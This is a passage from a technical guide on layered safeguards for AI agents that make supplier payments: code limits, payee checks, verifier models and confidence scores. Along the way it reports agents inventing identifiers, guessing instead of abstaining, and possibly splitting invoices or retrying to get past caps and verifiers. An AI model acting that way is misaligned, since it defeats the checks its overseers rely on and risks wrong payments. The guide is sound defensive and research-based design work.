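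Providers' rules encourage developers to use required fields. Willison, a software developer, noted in August 2024 that OpenAI's strict mode allowed no optional ones. Anthropic allows them but advises developers to use fewer, because each one makes the grammar larger. A required field can still let the model indicate that it doesn't know the value. In *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, a developer quotes one method from OpenAI's documentation, which is to let the field hold `null`, meaning no value. The payment schema does this for the invoice number and adds "unknown" to the list of suppliers.

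When Usman added an "insufficient evidence" value, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions and Claude Opus 4.8 invented them in 9% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 90%, and the nine open-weight models in 60% to 100%. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a related weakness in three small models that had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". Restricting them to that list made them better at choosing a tool when one was suitable. But when none was, they declined less often than when they wrote freely in four of six comparisons, by up to 29.5 percentage points. An "unknown" option for the supplier is therefore worth adding, but a company should test its agent on invoices from firms that are not in the file to see whether the model uses it.

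Minimum item counts in a schema cause similar trouble. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from documents that held fewer than the schema's minimum. Merely showing the minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. In a payment run, a schema with a minimum of three invoices could lead an agent to include one that is not due. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, and about half would pass a check that they appeared in it. Allowing "N/A" where the software enforced the minimum cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Sending the validation error back to the model increased padding, and for one model raised the share from 10.0% to 69.0%. It is safer to set no minimum and use code to check whether a short list is a problem.

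### Limits in ordinary code

The remaining rules depend on facts outside the call, such as what the company has already paid today. The payment tool can enforce them with a few lines of code (the figures are invented):

```
on pay_supplier(call):
    if supplier is "unknown" or not approved:          hold
    if supplier's bank details changed this month:     hold
    if amount, converted to euros, is over 25,000:     hold
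    if supplier's total today would exceed 50,000:     hold
    if agent has made 600 payments today:              hold
    if invoice is missing:                             hold
    if (supplier, invoice) is already paid or pending: reject
    otherwise mark (supplier, invoice) as pending and send
```

"Hold" means a person has to release the payment. The rules must be in the tool, not in the model's instructions, and the agent must have no other route to the bank.

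A value cap catches large slips, such as a payment of €184,000 for an invoice of €18,400. It does not catch a payment of the right size to the wrong firm, and a cap low enough to do so would also hold every typical invoice. An agent blocked by the cap may split the invoice into smaller payments, which is why the daily total is needed. A total for the whole company would have to be very loose. With 10,000 payments a month and 20 working days, the company in the example pays about 500 invoices a day, worth about €9.2 million, and one wrong payment would barely change that sum. A separate total for each supplier is much tighter. The daily limit on the number of payments stops an agent stuck in a loop of small payments.

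The list of approved payees blocks payments to firms that nobody at the company has vetted. The list is only as reliable as the supplier file, and it can't stop a payment to the wrong Northfield because both are on it.

Duplicate detection is meant to stop the agent from making a payment it has already made. Matching on supplier and invoice number together works for most invoices. Matching on supplier and amount would flag legitimate repeat payments, such as monthly rent, and matching on invoice number alone would confuse invoices from different suppliers that use the same number. The code has to mark the supplier and invoice number as pending before it sends the payment, because the bank may receive an instruction even if its reply never arrives. If the reply doesn't arrive, the code should check the payment's status with the bank before anyone tries again. This test misses a duplicate payment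 sent to a different supplier. If the agent has already paid invoice NP-2291 to Northfield Packaging, a later payment of the same invoice to Northfield Paper will not be flagged.

### An in-car agent with 25 checks

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a fuller design of this kind, AgentGuardUtil, for a voice assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. The model only drafts an action, and 25 "gates" written in ordinary code check the draft before the car does anything. One gate rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, as a provenance check does. Another rejects values outside the schema, such as a window called FRONT. A third, which payment agents also need, compares the agent's claims with its actions and sends back "I have closed all windows" if the agent has closed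 none.

The system also works out what state the car would be in after the draft ran. Under one policy, turning on the air conditioning requires closing any window more than 20% open. If the four windows stand at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the code prompts the model to add a call to close each of the first two. A payment tool does something similar when it adds the proposed amount to the day's total and compares the sum with the limit.

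Some gates detect definite faults, while others flag only possible ones. A second model, the critic, reviews the possible faults and may confirm or dismiss each of them. It cannot overturn a definite finding or add one of its own. If the critic judges badly, the system may lose a doubtful warning, but an identifier that no tool returned will still be flagged. Payments should follow the same rule, since checking whether an account number is in the supplier file does not require a model's judgement.

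Other parts of the design are better suited to use in a car than in a bank. After a limited number of revisions, the published procedure asks for one last correction and releases it without checking it again. If a gate crashes, the procedure treats it as having found no problems. A driver may prefer an imperfect answer to silence, but a payment should not go out if it still fails a check or if the software could not check it.

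In the test, the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and attempted 30 unseen tasks three times each. It succeeded at least once on 80.0% of them, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline, and all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%. The second measure matters more for payments, but the difference is a single task, which could easily be chance. The test also compared whole systems, so we can't tell how much the gates contributed. The assistant used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2. The gates are plain code, so most of the increase presumably came from the critic and the repeated drafts.

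The assistant did best on tasks designed to provoke hallucination, succeeding in 90% of single attempts, and worst on ambiguous requests, succeeding in 50%. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code can check whether the agent asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have asked.

### Checking the payee's name with the bank

Every check so far relies on the company's own records or on the user's instruction. If someone mistyped Northfield Paper's account number in the supplier file, the agent would copy the wrong number and the provenance check would pass it. The payee's bank has a separate record of who holds the account.

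Large UK banks have offered a check against that record, called confirmation of payee, since 2020. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the EU's version, verification of payee, since October 2025. In both, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank before sending the payment. The payee's bank compares the name with its own record and reports a match, a close match, no match, or that it could not check. For a close match, it normally also supplies the name it holds.

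The payer can usually go ahead despite a mismatch, and a bank that gave a proper warning is generally not liable. The company's code should therefore hold the payment unless the check returns a match, and the agent should not be able to override the hold. The EU rules also let businesses opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one file, as accounts departments often do. A company that has opted out doesn't have this safeguard for those payments, even if its bank advertises it. False alarms are likely when a supplier has sold its invoices to a finance company that collects the money.

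A match shows only that the name and the account belong together. The bank doesn't know whether the company owes the money, whether the amount is right, or which supplier sent the invoice. An account that a supplier no longer wants to use will also match if it is still open in the supplier's name.

Whether the check catches the mix-up therefore depends on which name the software sends. If it sends the name printed on the invoice, "Northfield Paper", with Northfield Packaging's account number, the bank should report a close match or no match, revealing the mix-up. But trading names would then cause false alarms here too. The company in the example avoids those alarms by sending the name from the supplier record that the agent chose, so the bank confirms that Northfield Packaging holds the account and the mistaken payment goes through.

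The other rules don't stop it either, because Northfield Packaging is an approved supplier, €18,400 is below the cap, and nobody has paid it for invoice NP-2291 before. The layer would have stopped nearly all of the 120 invented account numbers if the provenance check had not already done so. All 80 supplier mix-ups pass through it to the verifier.

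## Having a model check and revise the proposed transaction

The third layer is a verifier, which accepts or rejects a proposed transaction before it runs. Only the 80 supplier mix-ups remain, and catching them takes some judgement. A model can compare addresses, goods and payment history as well as names. It might therefore reject a bill for printer paper attributed to a packaging firm, without rejecting every bill from a supplier that uses a trading name. Whether it does depends largely on the evidence it receives.

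### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Evidence it receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same session | The whole history, including its own earlier reasoning | It may take its earlier claims as settled |
| The same model, in a fresh session | Whatever the developer supplies, without the earlier reasoning | It has the same gaps in knowledge |
| A different model | Whatever the developer supplies | It may be too weak to judge, and may still make similar mistakes |
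| A program that works out the answer again | The source records | It covers only what someone can write as a rule |

A program is the best choice for any check it can do. If an invoice has a purchase order number, a program can look up the order and compare its supplier with the one in the proposal. In the example, the invoices have no such number.

Checking programs need testing too, especially if a model wrote them. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates programs that models write to check agents' work. One that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a retail task rejected all nine correct cases because it expected structured data, received a plain customer ID, and failed each case before checking the order. Programs by Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 accepted the plain ID and judged all 17 cases correctly.

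A model that sees only the proposed transaction can't detect a plausible invented detail, however capable it is, because an invented account number looks just like a real one. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes this argument formally and tests it on an airline's customer-service agent. When the verifier couldn't see the conversation, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have changed a booking, because the verifier couldn't tell legitimate changes from forbidden ones. With the conversation restored, 26% of those runs succeeded.

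For a supplier payment, the verifier should see the clerk's instruction, the invoice and the full record of every supplier the search returned, so that it can at least compare the two Northfields. It should not see the agent's explanation of its choice, which might contain an invented reason such as "Northfield Packaging is the trading name of Northfield Paper". The system should not shorten long documents for convenience, since Ma and colleagues' judges often rejected correct values when the source had been cut.

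### Self-review

The simplest way to check a proposed transaction is to have the agent review it itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, then criticise and revise their answers with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where the wrong options often looked relevant.

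Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also found that debate between copies of a model was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of answers (83.0% against 88.2% with nine answers). The models tested are long out of date, but the objection to the earlier studies still applies to any test in which the revision loop is given information that a payment system would lack.

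Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to see them. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and "The answer is 3" appears in one place or the other. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it clearly knew the answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

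blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

Tsui found that one model corrected 90.6% of simple errors in the user's message but only 46.2% of the same errors in its own reply, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 49%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but often didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the conversations that developers use to train ordinary models contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake.

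Tsui notes that the 64.5% comes from errors he inserted, so it does not show that agents overlook two-thirds of their own mistakes. When he showed models errors they had really made, presented as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, but it suggests that presenting a proposal as someone else's work will not be enough to catch most bad ones. The blind spot was smaller in Claude Sonnet 4, at 41.4%, and small or negative in reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer.

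A payment to the wrong Northfield is a particularly hard error for a model to notice unprompted, because nothing in the payment contradicts anything else in it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow a visible failure, such as a contradiction, from those a model makes on doubt alone. The second kind is largely absent in ordinary models but appears consistently in reasoning models. Only that kind would help with the Northfield payment.

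Recent agents often check their work without being told to. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten models working at a command line almost always ran explicit checks once they had a complete solution. Telling such an agent to check its work may therefore change little.

### A fresh session or another model

Reviewing in a fresh session, which removes earlier reasoning that might bias the model towards its own conclusions, did not clearly do better than reviewing in the original session in one experiment. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. A fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. On a combined score that also penalises false alarms, the fresh session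 scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, but the difference could easily be chance.

The first version of Song's paper claimed a clear win for the fresh session, but he withdrew the claim after finding that he could not verify the records of one run. He still finds that a fresh session beats a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a related experiment of his in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62%. Having the agent reread its work repeatedly is therefore a poor use of money.

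In Song's study, a strong recent model found about half of the planted factual errors, but fewer than a fifth of the omissions and of the errors that depended on where the text would be used. It missed most of the errors with or without its earlier reasoning. The study was small and included no payments, but its results are a reason not to assume that a verifier will catch nearly everything.

A different model may judge in a different way. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave 100 olympiad mathematics problems to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which solved 52 of them. Three models then reviewed each solution: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b from another developer, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

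| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-block rate | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 15% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 52 |

The model that reviewed its own solutions caught the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct solutions. It kept the right answer in 15 of those cases despite its own criticism, and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. The weakest reviewer doubled the number of tokens the system used without changing any answers.

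The false-block rate matters even more in payments than in Tanveer's study, because nearly all proposed payments are correct. If Tanveer's rates held for the company in the example, self-review would catch 68 of the 80 supplier mix-ups but would also stop about 3,400 of the 9,800 correct payments. The other model would catch 45 mix-ups and stop about 190 correct payments. With self-review, a clerk would have to inspect about 50 correct payments for each mix-up found, and would probably stop inspecting them carefully.

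The rates won't carry over from olympiad problems to invoices. Tanveer tried only one reviewer of each kind, so we can't tell whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another developer or because it was a better reviewer. Its low false-block rate may also be partly due to the software, which counted any review it couldn't read as an acceptance. This happened in 16% of that model's reviews.

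### The Verifier Tax study

Mathematics problems don't involve most of what a transaction agent does. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on agents that looked up, changed and cancelled bookings and orders. It used the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which another model plays the customer. The study ran each of 165 tasks three times with every combination of two models and three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

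In the first design, the model called tools directly and nothing checked the calls. The second, Triad, split the work into three roles, all played by the same model. A planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the call, and a verifier approved or rejected it. The third, Triad-Safety, added the company's rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order, to the verifier's instructions. After a rejection, the actor received the reason and tried again.

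Sah and colleagues measured how often the agent reached the customer's goal and how often it did so safely. A success counted as safe if the agent had verified the customer's identity, obtained explicit confirmation and used no invented identifiers. Each cell in the table gives the overall success rate followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and domain | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
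| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success never rose above 5.3%. Sah and colleagues attribute the gap to poor recovery, meaning that the verifier detects a violation but the actor can't find a permitted way to finish the task.

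Failure to recover is only part of the explanation. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal while breaking a rule in 20.9% of its retail episodes, or about 72 of 345. The verifier presumably approved most of the offending calls, because an agent that had failed to recover would not have reached the goal.

The verifier's published instructions suggest why. They include the plan and the proposed action but not the conversation or the tool results, though the plan may contain some of those facts. They also require the verifier to approve every call that searches for a customer's identity, since the agent has to find the customer somehow. The verifier therefore approves a search even if the agent invented the name.

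One such search occurred in an episode with no verifier. A customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details, and asked for another way to verify the account. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, neither of which the customer had supplied. The tool accepted the search, and the benchmark scored the episode as a success.

A verifier following the published instructions would have approved this search too. A provenance check would have rejected it, and Sah and colleagues recommend adding a very similar check. Invented or unsupported identifiers were by far the most common violation in GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. The study's definition of a violation, read literally, might also count identifiers that the customer typed. If it does, the study understates safe success.

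The recovery rates should be read against the models' low success rate on these tasks even without a rejection or tool error. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 21% of the airline episodes in which Triad-Safety had blocked something. Across both models, episodes with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with a rejection alone. In retail, the reported recovery rate of almost zero after safety rejections rests on just three cases for GPT-OSS-20B.

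The increase in computation is clearer, with token use rising by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8 and model calls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The "tax" in the title refers to this increase, though part of it comes from the planner, which the simplest design also lacked. In August 2026 the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) noted that no independent team had replicated the verifier tax, and rated the certainty of the finding "Very Low".

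### Stronger models

GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B are small models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. The PolicyGuard experiments used GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on an updated version of the airline tasks. These three models are much closer to what a company would use, although newer models have since overtaken them.

PolicyGuard's verifier reads the full conversation, the airline's policy and a checklist for the tool being called, then marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it also writes a short message naming the missing step, such as asking the customer about insurance. It reviews only calls that change something, so searches add no overhead. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so the results can't be due to a stronger reviewer.

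With the verifier, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost all of the gain came from requests the agent should have refused. Every model then refused all 24 of these in all four attempts. Of the 26 tasks where the agent should have acted, the number completed in all four attempts stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet. A verifier that stops bad transactions without obstructing good ones is worth having for payments.

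An alternative system used fixed code checks that had access to the arguments of each call but not to the conversation. It blocked legitimate changes, which cut Sonnet's score from 72% to 58%. Code is therefore a poor way to check whether a customer agreed to something.

The evidence is still limited. There were only 50 airline tasks, and the improvement for some individual models could be due to chance. In retail and telecom, PolicyGuard raised GPT 5.4's score by only about one percentage point.

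*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports much larger gains from a verifier that runs before each of the agent's replies, not only before risky calls. The verifier follows a map of the procedure and tells the agent which required step comes next. GPT 5.4's average score across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%, and its telecom score from 19% to 61%. On a set of 40 retail tasks, the separate verifier raised the score from 57.5% to 72.5%, whereas putting the same map in the agent's own instructions, with no separate verifier, lowered it to 35.0%.

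### What should happen after a rejection

Much of the research assumes that a rejected answer must lead to a better one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for whether the revisions are worth making. If a detector flags N answers, a share π of them are wrong, revision repairs a share R of the wrong ones and damages a share D of the right ones, then

net gain = N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

In the paper's test, the detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Revision corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

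Unlike a question-answering system, a payment system can wait before acting. If those 540 answers had been payments and the system had held them instead of revising them, it would have stopped 473 wrong payments and delayed 67 good ones. The detector was almost useless for improving answers, but it would have been a valuable safeguard for payments. Low recovery rates, like those in the Verifier Tax study, are therefore a problem of cost and convenience as long as blocked payments stay blocked.

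Revision is worth trying when the verifier can supply the right value. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors when the verifier gave them the correct fact from a database. When another detector flagged an answer without supplying a fact, only 46% of the new answers were right. For a payment, a useful rejection would give the field, the correct value and the record that contains it, such as "The amount is €1,840.00. The total on invoice NP-2291 is €18,400.00."

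The agent should then change only the field in question. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a system for answering financial questions that works this way. It permits a local replacement for a suspected error in a number and an addition if something is missing, but leaves the draft alone unless past trials suggest that the edit will do more good than harm. Payment software can enforce this limit to one field by comparing the revised proposal with the original and rejecting it if any other field has changed.

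Revising the transaction won't fix every rejection. *AgentBetta* (2026) gives its verifier a third verdict, "indeterminate", and notes that a check may fail because evidence or a tool is missing, or because the agent lacks permission. If an invoice is unreadable, for example, someone has to get a better copy, because rewriting the payment won't help.

These considerations lead to a short procedure:

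```
verdict = verifier(instruction, invoice, supplier records, proposal)

if verdict is "accept":
    pass the proposal to the next layer
if verdict is "reject" and a record supplies the correct value:
    let the agent change that field once
    confirm in code that the new value matches the record
    run all the earlier checks again
in every other case:
    hold the payment for a person
```

"Every other case" includes a rejection based only on doubt, an indeterminate verdict, a timeout and a review the software can't parse. The software should count attempts per invoice so the agent can't get more attempts by starting a new session.

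### Why retries must end in a hold

The Verifier Tax system allowed three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system accepted the last one anyway. The researchers did this to keep episodes moving, and they counted any resulting violation. Only 28 episodes used the fallback, and only one of them succeeded. Success rates barely changed when the researchers recalculated the results as if the third rejection had ended the episode. In a payment system, the fallback would add risk with almost no benefit.

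The reported figures also suggest that allowing more attempts would help little. Over 95% of the 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections consisted of a single rejection. In the episodes that reached three, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so further attempts would probably have failed too.

PolicyGuide has a subtler version of the same gap. It intercepts the first unauthorised call after each user message, then switches its gate off until the next message, so an agent that repeats the call gets through. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the gate advisory. A payment gate has to stay on, as it does in *Soteria* (2026), where a program checks every tool call against formal rules before the call runs, even if an earlier attempt to verify the agent's whole plan ran out of retries.

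Retrying until the verifier accepts a transaction is dangerous even without a fallback, because each rejection discards an error the verifier can detect and gives the agent another chance to make one it can't. Suppose the verifier catches half of the 80 supplier mix-ups. With a single attempt, 40 get through. If the agent instead gets three attempts, picks the wrong supplier every time, and has an even chance of passing the verifier on each, only one mix-up in eight is caught all three times, so 70 get through.

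This is a worst case, because some revisions would fix the mistake and a verifier that sees the same proposal twice will often give the same verdict. But an agent that knows why it failed may change its explanation but not the supplier. The procedure above avoids this problem by requiring a revised payment to match a value in a record, even if the verifier approves it.

For the worked example, assume that the verifier sees the invoice and both supplier records, catches half of the mix-ups and stops 1% of the correct payments. No record shows which Northfield is right, so every rejected payment is held. Staff then have 138 payments to examine, of which 40 are wrong and 98 are correct. The other 40 mix-ups, worth €736,000, go on to the next layer.

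## Expressing uncertainty and deciding when to stop

In the fourth layer, the agent abstains when the evidence for a payment is too weak. In the example, 40 supplier mix-ups and 9,653 correct payments reach this layer. It needs a signal that tends to show more doubt about the mix-ups than about the correct payments, and a rule for how much doubt justifies stopping. Language models don't reliably provide either, partly because of how developers train and grade them.

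### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that the model will produce false output at least about twice as often as it would confuse valid and invalid statements if used as a classifier. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

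Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers select models by these scores, so models keep guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

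Their remedy is to state the price of an error in the question. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points each would still have scored higher by never answering.

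A model can abstain more often without following the confidence threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) showed this with 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. Most of the models barely used the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right.

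Moon's models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. It seems safer to have the model or other software produce a score and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in everyday prompts, but this matters less for payments, where a company can calculate one from its own costs.

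### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so nine in ten of the payments that get a score of 90% should be correct. A useful score must also separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every payment in the example a score of 98% before any checks would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of them are wrong, but the score would not help anyone find the wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

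The easiest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask how sure it is, but the answers tend to be too high and to vary little. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, the stated confidence of twelve models averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Those models are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2026)*, a preregistered study of commercial models, still found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average.

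Tools can make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's stated confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. After the model was trained to use a search engine, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions. With a tool that runs code, its confidence fell from 97% to 87% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results inflate confidence, whereas running code gives definite feedback.

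Looking up a supplier by key is exact, but a search by name can return the wrong supplier called Northfield, and because the record is real, it could make the agent more confident in the mistake. Training can help. When Xuan and colleagues rewarded a model for well-calibrated confidence as well as correct answers, calibration error fell by up to 68%.

Agents also work in several steps, and good scores on each step do not guarantee a good score for the whole payment. If an agent picks the right supplier 99% of the time and reads the right amount 99% of the time, it gets both right on 98% to 99% of payments, depending on whether the errors fall on the same invoices. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently predict failure better than the step number alone.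 Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when agents usually make the payment call.

Software can instead use token probabilities, which show how much more likely the model was to output S-1077 than S-1042. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model gave confidence scores above 80% whether or not it was right, but its token probabilities were significantly more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)* reports evidence that training on human preferences may damage the calibration of token probabilities, and that stated scores can then be more reliable. A company would have to compare the two on its own payments, if its provider exposes token probabilities.

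Two features of a payment agent can distort these probabilities. Constrained decoding inflates them, as when EUR went from 60% to 88.2% in the earlier example, so the software should read them before it blocks any tokens. And if the agent has already written "the supplier is Northfield Packaging" in its reasoning, the probability of the matching ID will likely be close to 100%, which shows only that the agent copied its own conclusion correctly.

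### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to run the model several times and check whether the answers agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes (2024)* uses the capital of France as an example. A model that has learned the answer will say Paris three times, while one that hasn't may say Naples, Rome and Berlin.

Simple comparison fails when answers differ only in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the groups, then

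semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, software can estimate them from the share of samples in each group. Suppose it asks the model ten times which supplier sent invoice NP-2291. Seven answers name Northfield Paper, in various wordings, and three name Northfield Packaging. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 0.69 if they split evenly between the two suppliers. For a tool call, grouping is easy because code can compare the supplier IDs.

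Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, but even two can help. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

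For an agent, the repeated runs should start from the clerk's instruction. If they all start after the supplier search, they share any error in it and will tend to agree.

### Errors that look certain

Agreement between repeated samples is evidence of truth only if errors vary from run to run, and some errors don't. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 samples and in its default reply. Semantic entropy detected these errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

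The other signals also did worse on consistent errors. One method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as its signal. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.75 on consistent errors and between 0.67 and 0.85 on other errors. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. *Semantic Energy (2025)* explains that agreement misleads because it measures how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers, not how likely it is to be true.

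The Northfield mix-ups could easily be of this kind. If the agent picks Northfield Packaging because the search lists it first, it may do so in all ten runs. The remaining 40 have also passed a verifier that would have caught the more obvious ones, so this layer probably does worse on them than it would on the original 80.

Checking with a different model helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues found that a model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. Adding signals from inside a second model improved detection of these errors. That result comes from trivia and science questions, however, and two near-identical names in a supplier file may mislead both models.

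### Conformal methods

None of these scores comes with a promise about how many errors a given cut-off will let through. Conformal methods add one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models (2026)* sets out the standard procedure, which for choosing a supplier would go like this:

1. Collect n past invoices whose right supplier is known.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the right supplier fits the model's output, such as the share of samples that chose a different supplier.
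3. Sort the scores from low to high. For a tolerated failure rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 999 invoices and α = 1%, it is the 990th score.
4. For a new invoice, score every candidate supplier and keep those at or below the cut-off.
5. If exactly one supplier remains and the agent chose it, let the payment continue. Otherwise, stop.

The suppliers kept in step 4 include the right one at least 99% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the score is, though a poor score will leave several candidates and stop more payments.

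The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new invoice is like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, so their order carries no information. A new model, a new invoice layout or a batch of new suppliers can each break this assumption. Earlier layers can break it too, because invoices that have passed a verifier are a selected group. The past invoices must therefore have passed the same verifier.

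Moon uses a simpler method that converts a model's scores into probabilities using labelled answers, but it also relies on new questions resembling the labelled ones. When the method used labels from one set of trivia questions to decide whether to answer questions from another, with a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than never answering.

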